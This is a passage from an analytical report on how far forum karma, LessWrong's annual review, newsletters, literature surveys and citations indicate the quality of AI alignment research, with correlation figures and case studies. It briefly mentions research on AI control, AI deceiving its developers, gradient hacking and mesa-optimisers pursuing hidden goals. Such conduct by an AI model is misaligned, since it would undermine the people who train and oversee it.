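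The actual weights rise much more slowly, as Knight Lee acknowledged. If members of the larger faction have 10,000 karma each and members of the smaller one have 5,000, their strong votes are worth 9 and 8 points respectively. The larger faction's comments then score 603 and the smaller faction's 264, a ratio of about 2.3. Most of a majority's advantage comes from having more voters, and the weights add the rest.

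Strong votes can do more harm when a few people care intensely. Jason, another commenter, gave the example of nine people who each cast a normal upvote worth 2 points while three cast strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7. The comment ends at −6, although three-quarters of the voters upvoted it. The nine could outvote the three by also casting strong votes, but they can't know they are in the majority. Jason worried less about the weights than about the freedom to use strong votes at will, since a user with 100 karma who uses them constantly can have more influence than a veteran who uses them sparingly.

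*Please don't vote brigade* argues that people who were already influential in effective altruism when they opened an account collect karma far more easily than unknown newcomers. This would make karma less useful for discovering talent, because the score would partly reflect a reputation that the funder already knew about. Established users on the Alignment Forum are also a narrower group. One LessWrong commenter who went through the list of forum users thought that it represented a particular viewpoint much better than it represented alignment research as a whole.

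Defenders reply that unpopular arguments still do well if made carefully. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought that the vote weights selected for quality and that any penalty for dissent was probably minor. Abraham Rowe noted that the system had been running long enough for any entrenchment to show, and that controversial posts still changed people's minds. Bob Jacobs answered that the people the system drives away are not there to complain. Jacobs had argued against claims about race and intelligence on the EA Forum, and lost points on older posts as well. This reduced Jacobs's voting power, and Jacobs largely left the forum.

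Giving heavier votes to people with a lot of karma improves the ranking only if they judge better. Stefan Schubert thought they did, and wanted larger differences in weight. Guy Raveh countered that long activity on a forum shows that someone knows what other users think, but is weak evidence that they know about reality. Nobody in these discussions had compared weighted and unweighted voting. One user, Linch, suggested ranking the same posts both ways, but admitted that it would be hard to find an independent standard of quality for checking the rankings. Readers' later judgements, which LessWrong's annual review collects, can serve as a rough standard.

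### Agreement votes and EigenKarma

With a single score, readers who think a comment is well argued but wrong have no good way to vote. In May 2022, in the thread under Arepo's post, Vaidehi Agarwalla asked for separate votes on usefulness and agreement. Both LessWrong and the EA Forum have since given comments a second score for agreement, which doesn't count towards the author's karma. A dissenting comment can now have high karma and low agreement, so its author doesn't have to lose standing for holding an unpopular view.

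Separate karma and agreement votes work only if people use them as intended, which nobody can enforce. On the EA Forum, posts still had no agreement score after comments got one. During that time, one instalment of a long critique stood at −5 points after 17 votes, although the original version had been highly upvoted. One user suggested that some of the voters had found it important but disagreed with it, and had no other way to express this. Because research usually appears in posts, the change had the least effect on the karma that matters most as a credential.

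EigenKarma, a more radical proposal, has no global score. Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development, which builds tools for the field, had a working prototype by early 2023. An upvote creates a link of trust from the voter to the author, and trust spreads along these links, growing weaker at each step. If Alice has upvoted Ben, and Ben has upvoted Chloe, then Chloe has a little karma in Alice's view of the site, even if Alice has never read her work. Even a million upvotes from people outside Alice's network would add nothing to it. The method resembles PageRank, Google's original way of ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts more than a link from an obscure one.

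An early version of the idea appears in a comment on *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*. The commenter hoped that everyone could one day invent their own karma scores, with the forum as just one of many possible views of LessWrong. EigenKarma would let a grantmaker start from a group of interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of AI models, and see which applicants that group trusts, directly or through others. Unlike with ordinary karma, the grantmaker would know whose judgment the score reflected and could try another group.

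Readers objected that votes would no longer be private under EigenKarma, since anyone could open a blank account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusted. They also objected that newcomers would be invisible to everyone until somebody inside the network upvoted them. Under ordinary karma, a stranger's post can collect points from other strangers.

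## Curated posts and the annual review as tests of karma

Readers cast most of their karma votes on a post soon after it appears, before anyone can tell whether its ideas will hold up. LessWrong also has two more deliberate ways of picking out good work. Its editors curate a handful of posts a month, and its users vote once a year on older posts, after they have had time to see which ones were useful. The annual vote therefore gives a rough check on the karma a post received when it was new.

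### How editors choose curated posts

A few moderators on the LessWrong team decide which posts to curate, without voting or scoring them. A moderator announces the choice in a comment under the post, usually with a reason. The team sends the post to newsletter subscribers and publishes an audio version on LessWrong's podcast of curated posts.

While planning the first annual review, the team conceded that curation was not a very high bar. They curated a post if they thought it made a good point. Had they required posts to be extremely well written, rigorous and useful, they would have curated almost nothing. They sometimes curated posts for other reasons, as with the results of the first review, which they curated mainly so that everyone would know them, not for the statistics or the writing.

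Most curated posts are not about alignment. At most two of seven curated posts that the podcast carried between 24 July and 26 August 2022 were alignment research. The others included advice on surveys, an essay on grieving and the story of a mountaineer. A funder who hears that an applicant has a curated post therefore needs to ask what it was about.

Curation is also a poor test of karma because moderators choose a post at about the same time as users vote on it, and can see its score when they choose. One critic of the forum complained that moderators curate a post soon after publication or never, and that the choice is the subjective judgement of a few people.

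### How the annual review works

According to LessWrong's page on the annual review, the review is the site's nearest equivalent to peer review. It usually runs through December and January and covers posts from the previous calendar year, so the review of posts from 2024 began in December 2025.

In the first two weeks of the annual review, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes, and any post with two votes goes forward. Four weeks of discussion follow, in which anyone, including the post's author, can review a nominated post. A post needs at least one review to reach the final ballot. Voting takes up the last two weeks, and the team then publishes a ranked list. The top fifty posts now go on a permanent "Best of LessWrong" page, and for the first three years the team also printed a selection as books.

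The final vote is quadratic, which means that strong votes cost disproportionately more than weak ones. In the first review each voter had 500 points to spend. One of them spent 465 on a single vote of −30 against a post called *Realism about Rationality*. This fits a rule in which a vote of strength *n* costs

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points.

Under that rule a voter could give nine posts a 10, using 495 points, or give all 75 posts on the ballot a 3, using 450. The system rewards people who know which posts they care about most, but it has loopholes. Authors could not vote for their own posts, but they could help them by marking down all the others. One voter admitted subtracting two from every default vote, partly for this reason.

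The team has changed the electorate several times.

| Posts from | Who could vote | How the team weighted the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Users with at least 1,000 karma | Equally |
| 2019 and 2020 | Users with any amount of karma | The main ranking counted voters with at least 1,000 karma, and the team also looked at everyone's votes |
| 2021 and 2022 | Users with any amount of karma | Votes from users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times |
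| 2023 and 2024 | Users with any amount of karma | Each vote multiplied by the strength of the voter's strong vote |

In *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025), Arnold explained the latest change. He disliked the sudden jump in influence at 1,000 karma and thought people who had shown good judgement for many years deserved more weight than someone who had just reached that mark. Most longtime users now get a multiplier of 8 or 9, and a few get 14. The people with the most karma now have the most say in the review, so any test of karma it provides is less independent.

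Participation has grown since 2020, when 59 of the 430 eligible users voted on 2018's posts. Of the 6,264 posts published in 2023, users nominated 662, about twice the 339 that *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) reported for the year before. Of the 662, 209 had at least one review and a positive vote total, and 408 people voted. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026) reports that 4,826 posts were published in 2024, of which 671 were nominated and 196 had a review and a positive total, and that 363 people voted. Only 135 of those voters cast six or more votes, so most judged five posts or fewer.

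Some written reviews examine a post's argument, and others look back on what the work achieved. In one self-review collected on the Alignment Forum's *Reviews (All Years)*, an author estimated that their post had brought forward a line of interpretability research by 0.1 to 4 months. Few outsiders could have made that estimate, but an author is hardly a neutral judge. At least six of the 31 prizes for reviews of 2022's posts went to people reviewing their own work.

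It is unclear how much reviews of individual posts affect the ranking. After the first annual review, Ben Pace of the LessWrong team wrote that several reviews had substantially changed his mind. The organiser of the annual review of 2024's posts mentioned a review that had influenced their voting, but added that not many had.

### Karma and the vote on 2018's posts

The first review seems to be the only one for which anybody has compared the vote with karma. Pace's *2018 Review* (2020) linked to a spreadsheet with the vote total and karma for each of the 75 posts, and a commenter calculated a correlation of 0.355 between the two. A value of 1 would mean that vote totals rose exactly in line with karma, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

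One post, *Affordance Widths*, greatly lowered this figure. It ended at about −140, and people in the discussion agreed that voters were punishing its author, whom they did not want in a book of the site's best writing. Without this post, the correlation rises to 0.425. Another commenter got 0.46 by comparing karma with a post's place in the ranking instead of its vote total, which limits the influence of extreme scores.

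Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight line through the other accounts for. The intervals in the table come from Fisher's method, which converts the correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of posts, and converts the results back.

| Comparison | Correlation | Share of variance | 95% confidence interval |
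|---|---|---|---|
| Karma and vote total, all 75 posts | 0.355 | 13% | 0.14 to 0.54 |
| The same without *Affordance Widths* | 0.425 | 18% | 0.22 to 0.60 |
| Karma and place in the ranking | 0.46 | 21% | 0.26 to 0.62 |

Karma predicted the later vote, but not well. If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.425 would mean that the post with more karma also did better in the vote in about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The intervals and the 64% are approximate because a few posts get very high karma, so karma does not follow a bell curve.

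The relationship was also weakest among high-karma posts, where a funder would most want to rely on it. One commenter saw a decent straight line in the plotted data up to about 150 karma and not much of a pattern above that. They suspected that popular posts attract votes because they are already popular. A member of the team pointed out that before June 2018 every vote automatically counted at the voter's full strength, which may have inflated the scores of well-liked posts from the first half of that year. A third person thought the line held all the way up apart from three outliers. There are too few high-karma posts to settle the disagreement.

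Karma and the vote agreed on *Embedded Agents*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, which won the review and was among the Alignment Forum's top-voted posts. But only 20 of the 75 posts were about AI. Even if the correlation among those 20 were also 0.425, the confidence interval would run from −0.02 to 0.73, so the first review can't establish that karma predicts the vote on alignment research.

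### Why the true figure could be higher or lower

The correlation is probably too low because the comparison covers only nominated posts. Users nominate popular posts because they remember them, but they nominate an obscure post only if they thought it was unusually good. Suppose that 100 posts have 20 karma each and five of them are good, while 20 posts have 100 karma each and ten of them are good. Across all 120 posts, karma is a useful guide, since half of the high-karma posts are good and only 5% of the low-karma ones are. Now suppose that users nominate all 15 good posts and five weak posts with high karma. All five low-karma nominees are good, compared with ten of the 15 high-karma nominees, so high karma is a slightly bad sign among nominees.

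However, the voters had seen the karma, which probably makes the correlation too high. High scores had made some posts easier to find and perhaps more appealing, and one participant guessed that people mostly voted for posts they had read. Many of the 59 voters had presumably also voted on the same posts in 2018. To that extent, the comparison measures whether voters were consistent, which gives a funder little evidence about whether their judgments were correct.

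Reputation may have raised both scores as well. Arnold (2024), writing as Raemon in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, recalled that the first ballot deliberately hid authors' names and that the team later moved away from this. Voters still recognised who had written *Affordance Widths*, and if they could recognise an unpopular author, they could recognise popular ones too. A member of the team worried afterwards that the vote had felt more like ranking posts by prestige than by truth or usefulness, though they thought the two rankings had mostly coincided.

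The vote was noisy too, and random noise lowers a correlation. A typical post had only 17 voters, and Pace estimated that two or three people with moderately strong views could move a post by about ten places. For half of the voting period, the ballot mistakenly listed the posts with the fewest nominations first, and 15% to 30% more people voted on those posts. Pace trusted the ranking to within about ten places. Nobody has measured the size of any of these effects, so the correlation across all of 2018's posts might be well above or well below 0.4.

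### The same comparison on the EA Forum

In the EA Forum's Decade Review, users rated old posts from −9 to +9, in some cases years after the posts were published. In *Karma Police*, Nathan Young took the top 150 posts in that ranking and looked for them among the top 371 by karma, as adjusted by the forum for its growth over time. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.47, which Young considered a passing grade.

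This figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends heavily on whether a post made the karma list and on an arbitrary choice of number. More than half of the 150 posts were not among the 371, and Young gave each of them a dummy rank of 1,000. The missing posts are more useful than the figure, since they show that a reader who had gone through the forum's 371 highest-scoring posts would have missed over half of those that users later valued most.

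Another EA Forum user compared karma with a standard that did not come from a vote. Nuño Sempere, a researcher who works on estimation, had estimated the value of some early winners of a prize for forum posts, in units of one good research paper. Across eight of these posts, the correlation between karma and his estimates was about 0.4, with a p-value of 0.3. The confidence interval by Fisher's method runs from −0.42 to 0.86, so the true correlation could be moderately negative or strongly positive. All eight posts had won a prize, so they differed less in quality than ordinary posts do. Sempere was trying to measure value rather than approval, but his estimates were still one person's judgement.

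### Where specialists and general users differed

LessWrong's team has sometimes counted the votes of Alignment Forum users separately. In the first review, this moved *Are minimal circuits daemon-free?* from outside the general top fifteen into the top ten overall. The post is about whether the smallest program that solves a task could contain a hidden optimiser with its own aims, and it is hard to follow without a background in the subject.

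General users and specialists disagreed about the winner among 2020's posts. Voters as a whole put the microCOVID project, which helped people estimate their risk of catching COVID-19 from everyday activities, first by a huge margin. Established users, those with at least 1,000 karma, preferred *Draft report on AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI might arrive, and Alignment Forum voters gave it a very substantial lead. Counting established users' votes three times still left microCOVID in first place. The rest of the top ten was nearly the same for all voters and established ones, though the tenth and eleventh posts swapped places.

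So who voted made little difference to whether a post reached the top fifty, at least that year, but it can decide which post wins. The general vote is a sensible way to choose the best of LessWrong, since microCOVID helped many readers during the pandemic. Someone hiring an alignment researcher would learn more from the specialists' vote.

The votes on 2021's posts show how a technical post can rank lower because fewer people vote on it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, came fourth. Eight of its 22 voters gave it the maximum score of 9. The winner, a short essay called *Strong Evidence is Common*, got a 9 from only four people but had about twice as many voters. One user said in another discussion that much of the AI writing was so technical that they often could not cast an informed vote on it.

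### The reviews finished in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 calculation cannot readily be repeated for alignment posts in either of the two latest reviews. The published ranking for 2023 gives each post's place but not its karma, and nobody seems to have published a correlation for that year or for 2024. Using current karma would be unfair because the team shows the winners and their reviews on the home page, which brings the winners more votes. A proper test needs the scores from before nominations opened. The team could produce these from its records of when each vote was cast, and a few hundred alignment posts over several years would make the interval much narrower.

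The 2023 ranking shows that the review is far from a measure of research quality. Judging by their titles, more than half of the top fifty posts were about AI, and first place went to *AI Control*, an influential paper on how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. But *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic paper that became a landmark in interpretability, came 74th, while a guide to interior decorating came 27th. Some voters may have been judging a short post that linked to the paper, or may have thought the paper needed no more attention. Whatever the reason, missing the top fifty that year is weak evidence that an alignment researcher's work was poor.

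Prediction markets give another hint of how well high karma predicts success in the annual review. *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars For 86 Cents* describes a LessWrong bot that opens a market whenever a post reaches 100 karma. Traders bet on whether the post will make the review's top fifty. Every market starts at 14%, while only about 1% of all posts published in 2024 could make the list. On these odds, reaching 100 karma improves a post's chances about fourteenfold, but six out of seven such posts would still miss the list. The title suggests that even 14% was too high, and that anyone who bet against a post at 86 cents on the dollar could expect a profit. Karma also helps a post directly, since posts with 100 or more are the default candidates for the review.

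### An alignment review inside the annual review

By 2023 many people in the field wanted a better review process than votes and comments. A member of the LessWrong team had heard this from Rohin Shah, by then at DeepMind, from Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety lab Redwood Research, and from staff at the funder Open Philanthropy. The team member had hesitated to set up anything official because researchers did not yet share standards of quality. In January 2023, in a post whose title begins *Review AI Alignment posts*, the team member suggested using the annual review as a trial and asked researchers to review in depth the 88 alignment posts from 2021 that users had nominated, starting with the ten that Alignment Forum voters had ranked highest.

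Shah replied that he didn't remember being in favour, and would not have commented if the post had not named him. He had often complained that alignment work was conceptually confused, or stated its points without arguing for them. But he thought a review would fix this only if the reviewers reasoned better than the authors, and he did not expect them to. He also thought reviewers would repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing, whereas the comments he usually found useful were about the details.

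Another commenter proposed a form with separate sections for a work's importance and its details. Shah agreed that academic reviewers assess both, but said they focus mostly on the details. He doubted that the forum's users could do the same, because their comments on existing posts did not engage well with details and most of them did not seem to know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper. Shlegeris wrote that he felt the same way about a review on the Alignment Forum.

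Arnold thought this position was self-defeating and probably mistaken. Shah and Shlegeris presumably thought they reasoned better than the authors who frustrated them, so they could write good reviews themselves. He accepted that they might have better uses for their time. But they did not need to wait for others to join in, because even one careful review would help a post's readers, and the practice could grow from year to year. They could also skip research they considered hopeless and review work they respected. If a highly ranked post was controversial, the team could publish it with short dissents from other researchers, so readers would at least know that the field disagreed. Arnold guessed that only one or two of the five leading posts had the faults Shah described.

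Shah answered that he already wrote technical reviews, some as comments on the forum but most as private feedback on papers, sent to their authors. Making the private reviews public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. He saw little benefit in documenting controversy, since everyone knew that researchers from different schools disagreed about the value of almost any work. He did not expect a review by a randomly chosen alignment researcher to be very useful for any of the five leading posts.

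One commenter argued that reviewers don't have to make fewer mistakes than authors, as long as they make different ones. In response, Shah accepted that he had overstated his case but still predicted that reviewers would not catch the problems.

Arnold and Shah agreed on more than it first appears. Arnold was unsure whether long reviews were worth the time of the people qualified to write them, and suggested that detailed criticism might be more useful soon after publication than two years later. Shah agreed that a good detailed review helps readers by showing whether the evidence is stronger or weaker than it looks. They disagreed mainly about who would write such reviews and whether public versions would be worth the extra work. Shah was thinking of other researchers, who can often get an expert's opinion by asking for it. A funder or employer outside those circles can't get that private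 feedback, so they would gain much more from a published review, even one that only recorded a disagreement.

Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret had reviewed Alignment Forum posts without waiting for the annual vote, in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, to find out what peer review for alignment might look like. Alignment posts still compete with everything else on LessWrong in the annual review, but some researchers accepted the invitation to review them. A year after the exchange, Shlegeris won one of the $200 prizes for a review of his own team's post on causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what goes on inside a neural network.

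## Replies and citations from established researchers

A detailed reply from an expert reveals more about a piece of work than a vote, which takes a second and shows only whether a reader approved. Writing the reply can take an hour or more, and few experts would spend that long on work they considered hopeless. If the expert writes that the second step of an argument fails but the conclusion holds under a weaker assumption, a funder who couldn't have found the mistake learns how serious it is and can see how the author responds.

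Counting replies loses most of this information, because some replies are corrections. The absence of a reply is even less informative. Rohin Shah estimated that nearly everyone in the field was reading his newsletter by 2019. Yet he reported in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) that, apart from one colleague, someone commented on its content only about once every three or four weeks. About half of the 173 issues listed in *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018) have no comments on LessWrong.

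Established researchers also recognise work in ways that usually take less effort than a detailed reply, such as summarising it in a newsletter, listing it in a survey of the field, linking to it from a later post or citing it in a paper. A researcher can link to a post after reading only its title, though a good summary requires close reading.

### The Alignment Newsletter

The newsletter began at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where someone had suggested that colleagues take turns collecting new papers. Shah was already doing this for himself and volunteered to do it for everyone. He sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018, and a year later it had 889 subscribers, several times the 100 to 200 researchers he thought the field contained. He looked up 25 subscribers at random and had met only eight of them. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in catastrophic risks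 from AI, so a summary could bring a forum post to people who would never have visited the forum.

Shah could decide in about five minutes whether to include something. Reading and summarising took much longer, and he and two other contributors spent 15 to 20 hours on each issue. He thought the opinions after the summaries were probably the key feature. Authors tend to overrate their own ideas, so readers benefit from the view of a researcher who didn't do the work.

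These opinions were milder than those Shah gave elsewhere. He had decided at the start to avoid strongly criticising any particular piece of research, and shared his stronger disagreements on the forum, by email, in conversation or in a version of the newsletter for his own centre. A funder reading the public version could learn what Shah liked, but could not tell whether a paper was missing because he thought it badly mistaken or because he had never got round to it. He also often left out good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand, so theorists were less likely to appear.

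By the time of his *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), Shah had 2,443 subscribers and was covering fewer papers at greater length. He had developed firmer views about alignment and chose papers partly by how well they agreed with them. He thought other researchers would have picked quite a different set. He told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work, even if they trusted his judgement completely, because he was often wrong about how important a piece was by his own standards. When he felt lukewarm about a paper and then talked to its authors, his opinion almost always improved. Authors who didn't know Shah had to rely on the paper alone.

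He also chose papers for what they would teach other alignment researchers rather than for their value to the world. Steady progress on a known problem, such as learning from human feedback, might matter a great deal but contain no idea that researchers needed to hear about.

### Yearly surveys

Larks, a pseudonymous writer with a background in investment, surveyed the field every year from 2016 to 2021 to help donors choose between organisations. The surveys compared each organisation's research with its budget and gave many papers their own paragraph and a verdict. Shah readily acknowledged that they covered far more than the newsletter did. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a response to one of the surveys, credits Larks with evaluating a large fraction of that year's alignment research. Larks included some posts by independent writers, but a donor could not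 easily fund an individual, and the surveys mainly judged institutions.

Larks also kept quiet about weak work but doubted that this was wise, because newcomers cannot know what everyone else has privately decided to ignore. Larks had met respected colleagues several times who admired work that Larks thought pointless, and had learned only by chance that others had persuasive objections to work Larks admired. In the 2021 survey, Larks also warned of a possible conflict of interest with any of the organisations reviewed, and said that not all such conflicts could be disclosed.

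No survey on that scale replaced it in 2022. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview from around that time, lists who was working on which problem and roughly how many people each effort had. The "shallow reviews" began in 2023. The first included any line of technical safety research that its lead author had heard of and that at least one person was still pursuing.

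| | Years | Size | How work got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter | April 2018 to July 2022 | 173 issues | Shah thought alignment researchers should know about it |
| Larks's surveys | 2016 to 2021 | Six surveys | Larks judged it relevant to donors comparing organisations |
| Shallow reviews | Since 2023 | About 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025 | It belonged to an active line of technical research |

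The newsletter's end date comes from the audio version of issue 173 in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. Shah had apologised in the previous issue for a long break and said he could not promise to resume a weekly schedule.

The third shallow review, by Arb Research, covers the year to 30 November 2025. The team collected more than 3,000 links, including every Alignment Forum post, papers with certain key phrases in the title or abstract, and everything by about 120 safety researchers. A language model did a first sort and people made the final selection. The team spent only about two hours on each line of research, but asked ten friends in the field to read the draft and then 50 specialists to check the parts they knew best. Unknown authors could be included if they posted on the forum or used one of the key phrases, but the 120 researchers' work was collected regardless of its wording.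 The team warned that leaving someone out was not strong evidence against them.

Non-experts can now survey the field. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* was written by someone new to AI safety who wanted a database that an AI system could search for papers relevant to a particular problem. An obscure paper can turn up in such a search even if nobody influential has ever mentioned it, though being listed in the database doesn't show that an expert approves of the paper.

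### Pingbacks

A pingback is a link from one forum post to another, which LessWrong counts as a citation within the site. In the site's 2023 count, *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, had 158 pingbacks and 870 karma. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and wrote most of the Sequences, so people would have discussed the list whatever its quality. Many of them disagreed with it. Paul Christiano, another of the field's best-known researchers, replied with a long post on where he agreed and disagreed. His post added one pingback to the count, which does not distinguish endorsement from criticism.

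Arb Research used such links to look for criticism of the work it reviewed. This is more useful than counting them, because a reader who follows the links to *AGI Ruin* can find the objections and judge whether they succeed. A count also gives a post that builds on a result the same weight as a reading list that mentions it. One newsletter issue can produce a dozen pingbacks even if its writer has used none of the ideas.

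Links also lead to more links, because people cite what they have seen other people cite. Suppose that two equally good posts start with one link each, and that every later author links to one of them with a probability proportional to the links it already has. Once the posts have 100 links in total, there is about an even chance that one has at least three times as many as the other, only because of luck in the first few links.

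### The logit lens

In August 2020 a writer under the pseudonym nostalgebraist published a LessWrong post on how to read the intermediate layers of a language model. Regular readers may have recognized the pseudonym, but it was not linked to a degree or employer. The idea spread well beyond the forum, and researchers later found in some detail where it works and fails.

GPT-2, the model in the post, processes text in small pieces called tokens and predicts the next one. For each position in the text it keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state *h*, and each layer adds a correction *F*:

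*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *F*ₗ(*h*ₗ).

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix *W*, which gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The logit lens applies this final step early, as if all the remaining layers added nothing:

LogitLens(*h*ₗ) = LayerNorm(*h*ₗ)*W*,

where LayerNorm is the rescaling. The result is a list of the tokens the model would predict if it stopped at layer *l*. In GPT-2 these early predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer, which suggested that the model forms a rough guess and then refines it.

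Other researchers used the lens to study how models learn from examples in a prompt, and applied the same idea to a model's weights. In 2021 nostalgebraist reported that the lens failed on GPT-Neo, another family of models, and proposed a partial fix that kept the last layer in place.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) examined the logit lens most fully, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. On two more models, BLOOM and a small version of OPT, they found that in more than half of the layers the lens's top prediction was often just the token the model had been given. Its predictions, averaged over a large body of text, were also biased, favouring some words far more than the model's final output did. In one GPT-Neo model the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, on a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. By comparison, the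 final outputs of two models in another family, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues traced the trouble to two assumptions. The later layers do not add zero on average, and different layers can represent the same information in different ways. Their "tuned lens" therefore learns a matrix *A* and a constant *b* for each layer, which translate the hidden state into the form that the last step expects:

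TunedLens(*h*ₗ) = LogitLens(*A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ).

They trained these translations to match the model's final predictions rather than the correct next words, so that training would not reward the lens for learning facts the model had not used. The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the original lens in every model family they tried, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. They also found that directions in the hidden state that strongly affected the lens tended to affect the model's output.

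This is about the most useful kind of expert reply for a funder. It credits nostalgebraist with the method, identifies the models on which the method fails, and explains why. Its criticism was harsh, but eight researchers are unlikely to have put this much work into an idea they thought worthless.

Machine-learning researchers have continued to use both versions. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) lists studies that applied the original to reasoning, multilingual models and safety. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives its formula and cites the pseudonym as it would any author's name. *Surrogate Fidelity* (June 2026) still used the plain logit lens for its main analysis. A check with tuned lenses on 100 prompts did not suggest that the choice of lens mattered much there, though it used only one training run.

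The idea was widely adopted, but some of the work built on it was flawed. *Steering off Course* (2025) re-examined DoLa, a related method that compares early and late layers to make a model's answers more truthful. DoLa's inventors had scored answers by adding up numbers that they treated as log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a longer answer normally gets a lower total. DoLa's numbers were all positive, so longer answers scored higher. This looked like an improvement on a test where the right answer was sometimes the longest. The later team could raise or lower the test score just by adding or subtracting a constant.

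The logit lens shows that an outsider's post could win recognition from people with no stake in the forum. But it was unusually easy to test, because GPT-2 was public, the method took a few lines of code, and anyone who doubted it could try it in an afternoon. Readers can't test a new argument about how an advanced AI system might deceive its developers that way. The logit lens also comes to mind because it succeeded, so it can't show how many equally good posts by strangers went unanswered. And nostalgebraist could use the citations to impress an employer only by revealing who was behind the name.

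### From a forum post to a conference, and a change of direction

In August 2022 Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum published a forum post about "grokking", in which a model that has only memorised its training examples later learns, sometimes suddenly, to solve new ones. They trained a tiny model to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and worked out that it did this by turning the addition into rotations around a circle. With Lawrence Chan and others they developed the post into *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, which was accepted for 2023 by ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Reviewers outside the forum therefore approved work that forum readers had seen months earlier. Nanda had already worked at Anthropic, so this is better evidence that forum readers could recognise good work than that an unknown researcher could get noticed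 there.

The post was part of a larger effort to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, which had impressed many established researchers. Shah named two issues of his newsletter after it, one in 2020 on the "circuits" hypotheses behind it and one in 2021 on an attempt to understand part of a network well enough to rebuild it by hand. The first shallow review listed Nanda among the people working on the ambitious version in 2023, with a guess of about 80 in total.

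By 2025 some leading supporters of reverse engineering neural networks had lost confidence in the full programme. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) has a separate entry for "pragmatic interpretability", which applies simple tools to concrete safety problems instead of trying to explain the network completely. The review lists Nanda under that entry and no longer under reverse engineering. His team at Google DeepMind announced the same change of strategy in December 2025.

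Much of the support remained. Arb Research listed 33 outputs under reverse engineering that year and 44 under sparse coding, a closely related method for splitting a network's activity into understandable parts, compared with three under pragmatic interpretability. Someone who had hired a researcher in 2022 because leading figures admired this line of work might still have made a very good hire. Nanda's change of mind about the larger goal did not invalidate the grokking result. But leading figures had admired the work partly because of what they expected the approach to achieve, and experts can misjudge that even when they judge each result correctly.

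### How often papers cite forum posts

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many arXiv papers cite Alignment Forum or LessWrong posts, but individual papers do cite them, for different reasons. Belrose and colleagues took a method from nostalgebraist and also cited Yudkowsky for the principle that a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction. That principle has a long academic history, and they cited several philosophers and mathematicians for the argument behind it. Other papers cite a forum post because it named a concept. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger for "gradient hacking", the possibility of a model influencing its own training to protect its goals.

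Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected much of the material needed for a proper count. Because new safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts, they added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work, for a total of 1,780 safety papers. They obtained the full text of nearly all of them and released their annotated data and code. Someone could search the papers' reference lists for links to the two forums and check whether the cited authors were members.

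Even a careful count would miss some influence, because authors may remove traces of the forum to satisfy reviewers. Larks noticed that a 2021 paper on imitation learning never used the term "mesa-optimisers", which refers to systems that arise inside a trained model and pursue their own goals, although its companion forum post explained clearly that the work was about them. Larks thought the omission, perhaps made because of reviewers, made the paper's significance much harder to see.

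### The circularity of expert recognition

All these signals depend on knowing who counts as an established researcher, and people judged that partly by the same signals. Replies and promotions from the first members drew attention to newcomers, some of whom became members whose own replies counted as recognition. Membership could depend on references from people in the field. Grants often followed recognition and paid for more work that established researchers would read.

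Curating other people's research could also make someone established. Shah wrote in 2019 that he was best known for the newsletter, and that he was more confident it had helped his reputation than that it had helped its readers. He was also a capable researcher, but a mention in the newsletter carried more weight as the newsletter made him better known. Some of these choices carried over into later surveys. Arb Research's search favoured about 120 known researchers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their 35 laboratories and individuals from earlier surveys.

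None of this means that the judgements were wrong. Every science relies on established researchers to train and select the next ones, and if the first group has good taste, it can pass that on. The danger is that agreement among its successors looks like independent confirmation. Suppose that *n* experts each assess a piece of research, and that the correlation between any two experts' errors is *ρ*. Their average is then only as reliable as that of

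*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are still worth slightly less than two. Nobody has measured the correlation for alignment researchers, but people who learned the subject from the same few writers on the same website probably share some blind spots.

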